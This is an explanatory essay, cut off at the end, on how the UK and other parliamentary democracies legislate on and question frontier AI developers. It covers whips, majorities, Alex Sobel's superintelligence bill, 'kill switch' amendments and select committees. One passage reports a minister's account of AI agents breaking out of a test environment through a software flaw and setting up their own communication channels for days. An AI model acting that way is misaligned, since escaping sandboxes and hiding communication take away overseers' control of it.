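# How democracies outside the United States oversee AI developers, and how citizens press their representatives to act

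## Who makes AI law in a parliament, and who answers to whom

Most democracies outside the United States make their AI laws in legislatures that work differently from Congress. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Japan have parliamentary systems, in which the government comes from the legislature and stays in office only while the legislature supports it. South Korea and Brazil elect a president separately, as Americans do. Switzerland's parliament elects a seven-member executive but cannot dismiss it. In the European Union, an appointed Commission proposes laws, and both the elected Parliament and the member states' ministers must accept them. These arrangements determine who can regulate the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and whether the representative a citizen writes to about AI has the power to act.

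### How a government comes and goes

British voters elect the 650 members of the House of Commons, known as MPs, but do not vote for a prime minister. The monarch appoints the person who can command a majority in the Commons, normally the leader of the largest party, and that person picks ministers from the MPs and the unelected House of Lords. In Australia and Canada, a governor-general appoints the prime minister. The support of the elected house is called its confidence. If a majority of members vote that they have no confidence in the government, the prime minister must resign or seek an election. By convention, the same applies if the government cannot pass its budget. A government defeated on an ordinary bill loses the bill but stays in office.

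A governing party can also change the prime minister between elections. Labour did so in July 2026, when Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer, while the MPs elected in 2024 kept their seats. *What do Labour's MPs and factions want to see from Burnham's government?* (Green, 2026) describes much speculation about his agenda at the time.

Ministers lead the majority, so they control most of the Commons' time. The standing orders give government business precedence at every sitting, except on a limited number of days reserved for the opposition, for backbenchers (members who hold no government post and are not official opposition spokespeople) and for private members' bills, which members other than ministers introduce and which seldom become law. Ministers can also limit debate on a single bill by asking the House to vote on its timetable. On 17 June 2026 MPs passed such a motion by 233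 votes to 94, and the voting record in UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026) shows that 231 of those in favour were Labour members. A majority party that votes together can decide what the Commons debates and for how long. A bill to regulate AI developers therefore needs ministers who want it, or who are at least willing to give it time.

Britain's second chamber, the House of Lords, can amend and delay most bills but cannot stop them for good. Australia's elected Senate can reject a government bill outright, and governments rarely have a majority there, so a senator from a small party may have more bargaining power than a British backbencher.

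### The whip, and the price of ignoring it

The word "whip" means both the party's instruction to its members on how to vote and the officer who enforces it. British whips send the instruction in writing and underline it according to its importance. Three underlines mean the member must attend and vote with the party. A minister who wants to vote the other way has to resign first. A backbencher can rebel and keep the seat, but the party may "withdraw the whip", which removes the member from the party in Parliament. The UK Parliament's *State of the parties* counts such members as Independents.

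An MP without the party whip cannot stand again as the party's candidate, and British voters mostly choose parties. *Partisanship and Personal Vote-Seeking in Parliamentary Behaviour* (Fleming, 2020) opens with a voter from the 1951 election who said, "I would vote for a pig if the party put one up". Party loyalty has weakened since then, but few expelled MPs would expect to win as independents.

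Labour has used the sanction freely since 2024. Its whips suspended seven MPs at the end of the new parliament's first big debate, on the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme. Four returned in February 2025 and two more that September, according to the Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?* The seventh, Zarah Sultana, left to form a new party. Karl Turner lost the whip after speaking out against plans to limit jury trials.

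Prime ministers also control backbenchers more quietly, through promotion. They fill every ministerial post, so backbenchers who want one depend on the person whose bill constituents may be asking them to oppose. American presidents have less of this influence because members of Congress must give up their seats to join the cabinet.

MPs who defy their party are safer in numbers, and some are later promoted, but their prospects depend on who leads the party by then. In the summer of 2025, more than 120 MPs signed an amendment against Starmer's flagship welfare bill. *How Keir Starmer's 2025 welfare rebels responded to the Milburn review* (Self, 2026) names two committee chairs and a former cabinet minister, Louise Haigh, among the rebellion's leaders. Ministers dropped the main disability cuts before the bill passed. A year later, Burnham gave Haigh one of the most senior posts in his government.

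On a few subjects, parties don't tell their members how to vote. These free votes usually concern matters of conscience, such as the assisted dying bill that MPs debated in 2024, and members are free to be persuaded by a letter. Regulating an industry is ordinary government business, and parties normally whip votes on it.

Members of Congress, by contrast, win their party's nomination in a primary, an election in which voters choose the candidate. Party leaders can back a rival but cannot remove a sitting member from the ballot. The president stays in office when the House of Representatives votes down a bill, so a member can oppose a bill without endangering the government. Members can also write major bills themselves, although House leaders largely decide which bills come to a vote.

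In April 2026 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, lost two important votes within 24 hours because members of his own party defected. Berlatsky (2026) argues in *Speaker Johnson's beginning of the end*, a hostile commentary, that the moderates among the defectors had until then seemed more afraid of primaries and of President Trump's anger than of sceptical voters at home. Primary voters can impose some of the party discipline on American legislators that whips impose in London.

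### Counting the rebels

The Institute for Government put the UK government's working majority at 167 on 24 August 2026, and it was the same in early November. The House of Commons has 650 seats, but the Speaker and three deputies do not vote, except that the Speaker breaks ties, and the seven members of Sinn Féin, an Irish republican party, do not take their seats. Labour has 403 of the remaining 639 votes, and everyone else has 236.

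Each Labour MP who votes with the other side takes one vote from the government and adds one to its opponents. The government still wins by 320 to 319 if 83 rebel, but loses by 319 to 320 if 84 do. (The Institute puts the number needed to defeat the government at 83, which is one too few.) If the rebels stayed away instead, defeating the government would take 168 of them. The law allows up to 95 ministers to sit in the Commons, and if all 95 do, the 84 must come from the other 308 Labour members, more than a quarter of them.

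Republicans had a tiny majority in the US House in early December 2026. The House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* listed 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats and one independent, and then one of the Democrats resigned. Two Republican defectors are enough to produce a 216–216 tie if the independent votes with the Democrats, and three if he votes with the Republicans. A tied vote fails, as PolitiFact explained of the same Congress.

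That House's term ends within weeks. Democrats won 260 seats in the November elections, the largest majority for either party in more than 30 years (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Republicans had 173, with two races still undecided. On those figures, 44 Democrats would have to vote with the Republicans to defeat their own party, and the last two results can change that number by at most one.

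| Chamber | Majority party | All others | Defectors needed | Share of the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons, August 2026 | 403 | 236 | 84 | 21% |
| US House, early December 2026 (independent counted with the Democrats) | 218 | 214 | 2 | 1% |
| US House from January 2027 (declared seats) | 260 | 173 | 44 | 17% |

From January, then, the two chambers will look rather alike on paper. What will still differ is the price each defector pays.

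The British figure is also unusually high. The working majority of 163 in early 2025 was already larger than that of any post-war prime minister except Tony Blair in his first two parliaments, according to Politics Home's *The Professor Will See You Now*. The Conservative government that left office in 2024 ended with a working majority of 46, so 24 rebels could have defeated it. Michele Swers, a professor of American government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" in a narrowly divided House. The same is true in Westminster, so a backbencher whom ministers can ignore in this parliament may be worth lobbying in the next.

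In the June vote on the timetable, a switch by 70 of the 233 supporters would have reversed the result. All these calculations assume that every member votes, but members are often absent. *Johnson urges Republicans to show up to work* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that Republican leaders in Washington cut the House's week short in November 2026 because 14 of their members had missed votes, 11 of whom were not returning in the new Congress.

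Large groups of backbenchers seldom need to defeat a bill, because ministers can also count the votes against them. In August 2026 close to 100 Labour MPs, more than the 84 needed for a defeat, were pressing for a national commission on electoral reform, according to a Guardian report relayed by Mahmood (2026) in *Andy Burham to face first major test*. *Andy Burnham Insists He Still Backs Electoral Reform After Amendment Blocked* (Mortimer, 2026) reported in September that a reform amendment had been blocked but that ministers had offered cross-party talks on the voting system. Later that month Burnham made reform a headline of his party conference speech. It is hard to say how much of this the backbenchers achieved, since Burnham favoured reform anyway, and Politics Home's *Burnham Faces Labour MP Resistence On Electoral Reform* (2026) found other Labour members unenthusiastic. Still, the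 episode gives a fair idea of the scale on which a campaign about AI would have to work, with each MP won over by a constituent counting as one of the 84.

### Whom a citizen writes to

Britain and Canada elect one member for each district by first-past-the-post. The candidate with the most votes takes the seat and the others get nothing, according to a Brookings account of British politics. A party can therefore win a majority of seats with a minority of the vote, as Britain's Labour Party did in 2005, when it won about 55% of the seats with just over a third of the vote. Each citizen has only one MP, who may belong to a party the citizen dislikes or be a minister bound to defend the policy in question. Australians also have a single member in the lower house, whom they elect by ranking the candidates, but they can write to their state's twelve senators as well.

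Proportional systems give a citizen several representatives. Since May 2026, each of Wales's sixteen constituencies has elected six members to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, from closed lists, in which the party sets the order of candidates. A resident of Cardiff therefore has one MP in London and six Senedd members. Elections to the European Parliament are also proportional. Japan and South Korea combine district members with party lists, while Brazilian and Swiss voters can favour individual candidates on a list. If Burnham's reform goes through, British voters may one day also have a choice of MPs to approach.

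Citizens may have more representatives to write to without any of them having more reason to listen. A member elected from a closed list depends for re-election largely on the party officials who rank its candidates. In the research Fleming reviews, legislators do more to build a personal following where citizens vote for individuals and local activists choose the candidates.

Fleming's own contribution concerns voters' party loyalty. A quasi-experiment in New Zealand and a survey experiment in Britain both indicated that an MP's work in parliament can win extra support, but largely from people without strong party ties. Records of the bills that British MPs proposed between 1964 and 2017 fit that result, since members in marginal seats worked harder than those in safe ones only when party loyalty among voters was low. Comparisons between individual constituencies gave more mixed results.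 This evidence suggests that MPs have most to gain from taking up a constituent's worry about AI when they hold marginal seats with many voters who lack strong party ties. Even there, the least risky response for an MP is a speech or a written question, which causes no trouble with the whips.

### Developers in other countries

Even if parliament passes a law on frontier AI, whether because 84 rebels come forward or because ministers need no persuading, most of the companies it concerns are based abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the United States; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have theirs in China. Exceptions include Mistral, in Paris. Google DeepMind runs its research from London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American. Congress can order an American developer to meet certain conditions before it trains a model, and American officials can go and check.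 A legislature in London, Ottawa or Canberra can pass the same law, but would find it harder to enforce because most of the developers' staff, computers and money are abroad. A parliamentary committee also cannot easily compel a chief executive who stays in California to give evidence.

Such a legislature's strongest power over developers is control of access to its market. It can forbid a company to offer a model in the country unless the model meets set conditions, wherever the company has its headquarters. This power depends on the size of the market, since a developer will be more reluctant to give up the European Union's 450 million people than a country of five million. It takes effect only when a company offers the model, which is too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. It also works poorly on models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers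 that make up a trained model, because anyone can download and run them.

Data centres give a government something physical to regulate. Officials can attach conditions to planning permission, grid connections and subsidies, though a developer who finds the terms too strict can often build in another country. Public contracts are a simpler way to set conditions. A health service or defence ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier accepts outside testing, but the contract binds the supplier only for what it sells to that customer.

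A government's remaining option is to ask developers to cooperate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is not a regulator and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. This cooperation can give officials early access to models, which would be hard to secure through a British statute, but a company can stop cooperating without breaking the law.

A citizen's letter about AI has to go through more steps to affect the law in a parliamentary country than in the United States. An American writes to someone who can draft a bill and vote on it, and the resulting law would bind most of the leading developers because they are based there. A British, Canadian or Australian voter usually writes to someone who needs a minister's agreement to change the law, and the minister then has to find a way to make a foreign company comply. The questions for each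 country are therefore who can bind a developer or make it answer questions, and at what point a citizen's message can influence what those people do.

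## How an AI bill gets onto the agenda or is kept off it

A British minister who wants a new law must first get it into the government's programme for the parliamentary session, which usually lasts about a year. Departments propose more bills than Parliament has time to pass, and a cabinet committee chooses among them. The monarch then announces the programme in the King's Speech. Ministers can drop a bill at this stage without any MP voting against it, and the public may never learn who objected. The rules for frontier AI developers that Labour promised in 2024 have not got past this stage.

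### A promise from 2024

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes a similar commitment in the documents for the July 2024 King's Speech. The speech itself was more tentative, with ministers promising only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. They announced more than 35 bills that day, but no AI bill.

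Ministers repeatedly delayed the bill, even though Labour had promised it in its manifesto and had a very large majority in the Commons. By convention the House of Lords does not vote down a bill promised in the governing party's manifesto, so the promise should have made it easier to pass. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a law would come within a year and would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By the following June he was planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, and had postponed it to a later session. When a peer asked about it in November 2025, a minister replied, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

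Plans for a UK law on testing AI models before their release reportedly lapsed late in Starmer's premiership. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government told the Lords in July 2026, the month Burnham replaced Starmer, that "we will legislate where we need to". In mid-October, Rough could still find no government bill on the most powerful models.

### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

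Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Burnham's cabinet, argued against a frontier AI bill at Labour's conference in September 2026. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities across nearly all fields. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

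The copyright half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can legally train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. One that copies other people's work without a licence risks being sued by the owners, but probably not being prosecuted. Breese also describes the suit by Getty Images, a picture agency, against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law may discourage developers from training in Britain, but it gives ministers no say over models that a company trains in California and then offers to British customers.

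The infrastructure shortage is real, but the government is trying to end it. The minister who promised in July to legislate where necessary also told peers that Britain was investing in "AI growth zones", where the state helps companies build data centres. If that policy works, Narayan's practical obstacle will shrink.

Ministers have better reasons than these, and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave one on the BBC on 6 December. He said a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He added that companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and later in China, and that losing access to them would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

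Some evidence on the size of that risk comes from research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited in Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece hostile to regulation. The research found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. So the EU, which has a comprehensive AI law, missed or waited for only four more releases in every hundred than Britain, which has none. The comparison may understate the risk of a British law, though, since Britain is a much smaller market to give up. The risk would also depend on the law's content. A company would have little reason to leave over a duty to let officials test a model that it already lets them test.

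Another reason is that Britain already has regulators. In January 2026 Lord Leong, speaking for the government, defended what he called a "proportionate, context-based approach", in which existing bodies apply common principles such as safety and fairness to AI in their own fields (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the debate). A medical regulator presumably knows more about the dangers of a diagnostic tool than a new AI regulator would. But sector regulators mostly deal with products already in use, and have much less to do with a general-purpose model that its developer is still training or using only inside the company.

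In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 7 September about incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond their instructions. One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another incident, hundreds of agents set up their own channels of communication and used them for several days. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all reported incidents. Narayan argued that these had happened in environments built to test or extend the models' limits, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The government responded with guidance and £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding when agents cause incidents.

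If good practice would have prevented the incidents, one could as easily conclude that the law should require it. Narayan came closer to that view in October. He told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks, and that ministers had spent weeks in talks with the developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to models before their release. The talks succeeded, and the models AISI was testing included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A government with a legal right to test would not have needed to ask. Ministers fear that they could lose their current access by demanding such a right, but nobody can be sure of that without trying it.

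Ministers have not ruled out a law. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) wrote of "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also confirmed that he had not written to his cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. Ministers commonly write such letters to seek agreement to a new policy, so his denial suggests that no bill was close. Khan (2026) observes in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that at the start of December Burnham had four principles for AI but had not committed to legislation.

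### Alex Sobel's ban

A backbencher can put a bill before Parliament without a minister's consent. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, did so on 8 September with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law. The slot comes early in the day's business, when more MPs and reporters are likely to be there than in the evening.

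ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating an artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible for it. Since nobody has built such a system yet, the bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting its precursors. Offenders could face large fines or prison.

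The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban through an international agreement. This is the provision that matters for most leading developers, because they are based in places such as San Francisco, where British police have no power of arrest.

The bill's chances are poor. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) gave 13 November as the date for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles. That was a Friday, when the Commons normally considers private members' bills. It sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for them, and bills from the twenty MPs who win a ballot take priority over those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule. If the House reaches a Ten Minute Rule bill after the time for debate has run out, a single MP can block it that day by shouting "Object".

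If a bill does get a debate, its opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends. To stop them, its supporters need at least 100 MPs to vote to close the debate, on a day when many members are in their constituencies. Ministers can also block a bill that would cost public money, as a system for monitoring AI development probably would, because only the government can propose the resolution authorising the spending. A private member's bill that hasn't passed by the end of the session lapses. The government has said that Sobel's bill is not the right approach, so he can expect no help from ministers.

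A bill from an ordinary member of the US Congress also usually fails, but its sponsor can try to bargain for a committee hearing or attach the text to a larger bill, and no minister can refuse to fund it. A British sponsor mainly gains publicity and a text that a later government could adopt.

### What a letter or a debate can force

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue a treaty in 2027. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

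This is impressive support for a proposal that would once have sounded like science fiction, but a prime minister can refuse a letter as easily as a petition. The signatories are too few to supply the 100 votes needed to close a Friday debate, even if all of them were MPs, and many sit in the Lords. The former ministers among them can help more, because they know how Whitehall works and can phone people who still run it.

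On the day of the letter, one signatory, the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, also submitted a written question, which the government must answer, unlike the letter. He asked whether ministers were discussing international rules for superintelligence with other governments. The government replied 17 days later. It mentioned AISI's work with its foreign counterparts and an international network on AI measurement that Britain chairs, and repeated that existing regulators oversee most AI "at the point of use" (Goldsmith and Wood (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*). It reported no talks on a treaty. A written question can thus put a government's position, or the lack of one, on the record, although the minister decides how to word the answer.

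Members can press harder in a debate. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, another Conservative, asked in the Lords what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Speakers who shared his worry disagreed about the remedy. According to Westminster Brief's record of the debate, one wanted to strengthen the government's testing institute "in a way that does not impede growth", while another blamed the danger on companies that develop AI without accountability. Peers held the debate in Grand Committee, which meets outside the main chamber and cannot hold votes. Lord Leong's defence of existing regulators came two weeks later, in the main chamber. On both occasions, the government only had to send a minister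 to answer.

The Lords give such subjects more time than the Commons do. Many peers are retired ministers, scientists or officials, and because they are unelected, they have no constituency casework and can't lose their seats at an election. The drawback is that citizens have no peer of their own to write to.

In the Commons, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, secured a debate on AI safety in December 2025. Members held it in Westminster Hall, a second debating room, and spent part of it on harms constituents already faced, such as chatbots that gave people with eating disorders advice on losing more weight (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, took part.

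Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, sought a debate in the main chamber. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026), on the news site Nation.Cymru, announced it for the evening of 26 October 2026, but it seems not to have taken place then. On the morning of 19 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake would open the debate later that day and that it would be the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. This is consistent with the Westminster Hall debate, which was held outside that chamber.

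Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on what he calls "runaway machine intelligence", and British leadership on an international agreement through the G20. He got time for the debate through the Backbench Business Committee, a cross-party group that chooses subjects for some of the days the government does not control. This gives a member from a party with four MPs a real opportunity, because ministers cannot keep a subject off those days and one of them has to reply. But they can ignore any motion the House passes. Reynolds rejected a frontier law 17 days after the date of Lake's debate.

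### Adding a clause to someone else's bill

Backbenchers have a better chance of changing the law when they can amend a government bill on a related subject. Such a bill already has parliamentary time and ministers' support, so a member need only persuade the House to add to it. Before introducing his ban, Sobel tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services such as energy, health and water, and for some of their suppliers. His amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), dealt with emergencies.

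The clause would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* sets three conditions. A network covered by the bill must have been compromised, an AI system must have caused or contributed to the compromise, and the result must be a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and affected companies could go to the High Court, which could cancel the order or award compensation.

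Most of the clause concerns preparation. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they could reopen. These duties matter most in practice, since an order to switch off a data centre is of little use if nobody there knows how to carry it out quickly. *Computer Weekly* reported the proposal under the headline *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

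The clause would still have given Britain only a limited power to shut AI systems down. Ministers could not have shut down a server in Virginia, even one that British hospitals depend on. The definitions also cover only systems that a data centre makes available to many people in the UK or to essential services. That leaves out models that developers are testing in private, although several of the summer's incidents began in test environments. And under the clause, regulations "may" create the powers, so ministers could have accepted it without ever creating them.

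Eleven other MPs signed NC12 with Sobel: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. Including Sobel, eight Labour MPs signed it, whereas it takes 84 rebels to defeat the government. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026 together with a long list of others. Another amendment in the group would have required officials to send AISI, within 72 hours, the technical details of any reported incident that materially involved machine learning. Grouping amendments saves time, but MPs must then divide their attention between a proposal to switch off data centres and proposals about supermarkets, council computers and parts made abroad.

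When the bill was in the Lords in October, ministers were still considering how it could deal with loss of control over AI. Narayan mentioned the reporting of near misses and the sharing of lessons from incidents, and promised to discuss proposals with members of both Houses. Within days the government tabled a new clause of its own. According to Smith, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under it as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model.

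Smith objects that the government introduced these powers at the last stage for substantial amendments, and that members would probably have only one day, 26 October, to examine them. Even someone who wants the powers could reasonably object, because a stand-alone bill would have gone through a committee that could call developers, engineers and critics as witnesses.

The clause also complicates the government's claim that it does not need a frontier law. In December Reynolds rejected legislation to slow the development of frontier AI, not powers to inspect and test, and ministers were evidently willing to seek those powers once they had a bill to put them in. As Smith describes them, the powers depend on an essential service using the model, so they would be weakest against a system that no customer has seen yet.

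It is hard to say whether Sobel and his allies brought this about. NC12 had put the idea of AI emergencies before ministers by June. But the agents' escapes became public over the summer, and Narayan cited the incidents and the pace of AI progress as his reasons. After an MP's amendment fails, a minister often proposes something similar, and the MP can rarely prove the connection.

### Why ministers moved quickly on Grok

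Ministers can act on AI within days. In early January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to turn photographs of real women, and of some children, into sexualised images. On 12 January Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. The same day Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs that she would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent. Later that week X said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The offence took effect in early February.

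Kendall could move this quickly because Parliament had already legislated. It had created the offence in June 2025, in the Data (Use and Access) Act, but ministers had not yet brought it into force. The Online Safety Act of 2023 already made X responsible for dealing with illegal content and allowed Ofcom to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The government could add anything missing to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament.

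The politics were easier too. The victims were identifiable and included children, almost nobody defended the images, and MPs did not have to judge a forecast about future technology. Ministers also had little reason to worry that Britain would fall behind if X withdrew the feature. X faced pressure from other countries as well, including Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok, so the company's retreat was not due to the British government alone.

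The government moved more slowly where no law was ready. The Online Safety Act did not clearly cover every chatbot, particularly those that people use alone rather than on a social network. Ministers used the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to give themselves power to close the gap by regulation. A minister has since cited that power in the Commons, when an MP complained that the government relied on voluntary commitments (Westminster Brief), but ministers had not used it by mid-October (Rough). On 8 December the culture department opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the rules (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). It will close in late January 2027, a year after the scandal.

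A frontier AI bill has even less to build on. There is no existing offence to bring into force, no regulator already has powers over developers, and the harm its supporters fear most has not happened. A constituent who writes to an MP about such a bill is asking for something ministers would have to create from scratch. Asking the MP to support a particular amendment to a bill already before the House is a smaller request, and the MP can act on it within weeks.

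### Canada's lost bill

In Canada, an AI bill failed even after the government had introduced it. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government presented the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm, keep records and tell the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause serious harm. The minister could have ordered them to stop using a system that posed a serious and imminent risk. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

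The original text left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of parliament could not tell which companies they were regulating. Late in 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the minister proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose AI. By then the bill was with a committee of the House of Commons, where the Liberals had no majority. The committee also had to work through the whole privacy reform. The bill was still there on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced he would resign and had Parliament prorogued.

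In Canada, prorogation ends a parliamentary session and every government bill that has not become law. The House can vote to revive a bill in the next session at the stage it had reached, but an election followed in April, and after an election a government has to start again. The AI rules died after two and a half years without any vote to reject them. Canadians who had spent those years writing to committee members about the Act saw it fail because of a leadership crisis unrelated to AI. An American president cannot end bills this way, and bills in Congress remain alive until its two-year term runs out.

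The next Liberal government, under Mark Carney, did not bring the Act back. Evan Solomon, whom Carney made Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said early on that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. A narrower measure, Bill C-34, followed in June 2026. It covers chatbots, which the public already uses, but not how developers train and test frontier models before release.

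## How parliamentary committees question AI developers and ministers

Members of parliament can question AI developers and the ministers who might regulate AI, even when they cannot pass an AI law. In Britain they do this mainly through select committees, which are cross-party groups of members that investigate a subject, take evidence and report, but cannot make law. The Commons has one for each main department. In autumn 2026, several committees took up AI at the same time.

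### How an inquiry works

A committee chooses its own subjects, and ministers cannot stop it from opening an inquiry. They cannot easily fill it with allies either, because MPs elect most chairs by secret ballot and each party elects its own members. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report on frontier AI, criticised the Labour government even though seven of the eleven members behind it are Labour MPs, including the chair, Liam Byrne.

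Next, the committee usually publishes a list of questions and asks for written evidence. Anyone may answer, expert or not. Committees want facts, experience and proposals, so a nurse who describes how a hospital uses an AI tool will help them more than a hundred copies of a campaign's message. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) drew on a little over 70 written submissions, few enough for staff to read every one.

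Members then question witnesses in public, agree on a report and publish it with recommendations. The government is expected to respond to each recommendation within two months, but it may reject them all, and a minister who replies late faces few consequences.

The full process is slow for a subject like AI. The human rights committee, which has members from both Houses, opened its inquiry in July 2025, held ten hearings and reported 14 months later. By then the country had a new prime minister, and the committee conceded that "no report can keep pace" with the changes AI is causing. Byrne's committee worked faster, holding its hearing on 13 October, agreeing a report on 10 November and publishing it eight days later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) explains that the inquiry will stay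 open so that members can return to questions that companies or ministers have not answered. The committee will ask for written evidence on one narrow topic at a time. Alongside the November report, it published a call for evidence on Britain's part in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Citizens who want a treaty can respond to that call without going through an MP.

### What a committee can demand

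The House gives its departmental committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". The Joint Committee on Human Rights can likewise require documents and examine witnesses. In practice, committees nearly always begin with an invitation, which a company can decline without breaking any rule. Newspapers tend to make these invitations sound sterner. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reported that four developers had been "summoned", while the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) correctly described them as "invited".

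If a witness refuses, the committee can issue a formal summons. If the witness ignores it, the committee can only report the matter to the House of Commons, which may declare the person in contempt. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and many lawyers doubt that it could do either today. Dominic Cummings, who had run the main campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before the culture committee in 2018, even after the House ordered him to. MPs formally admonished him in April 2019, and three months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making such a refusal a criminal offence, but the government at the time did not legislate.

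Committees have more leverage over someone who is in London. In November 2018 the culture committee learned that Ted Kramer, an American software entrepreneur, was visiting with internal Facebook documents obtained through a lawsuit in California. The chair sent the Serjeant at Arms, the official who enforces the House's orders, to Kramer's hotel. Kramer handed over the documents after a warning that he risked a fine or prison, and the committee published many of them. The same committee spent much of that year asking Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to testify. He stayed in the United States, where a British summons has no force, and sent other people instead.

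A committee of Congress has considerably more power over an American executive. Defying its subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and two former advisers to President Trump, Peter Navarro and Steve Bannon, each served four months for it in 2024. But the committee's majority normally controls subpoenas, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

AI companies have reasons to accept a British parliamentary committee's invitation to give evidence. They sell to the British government, want a say in future rules, and want to avoid the bad publicity of not attending. But these reasons do not oblige them to send the person MPs most want to question.

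### Four developers in an hour

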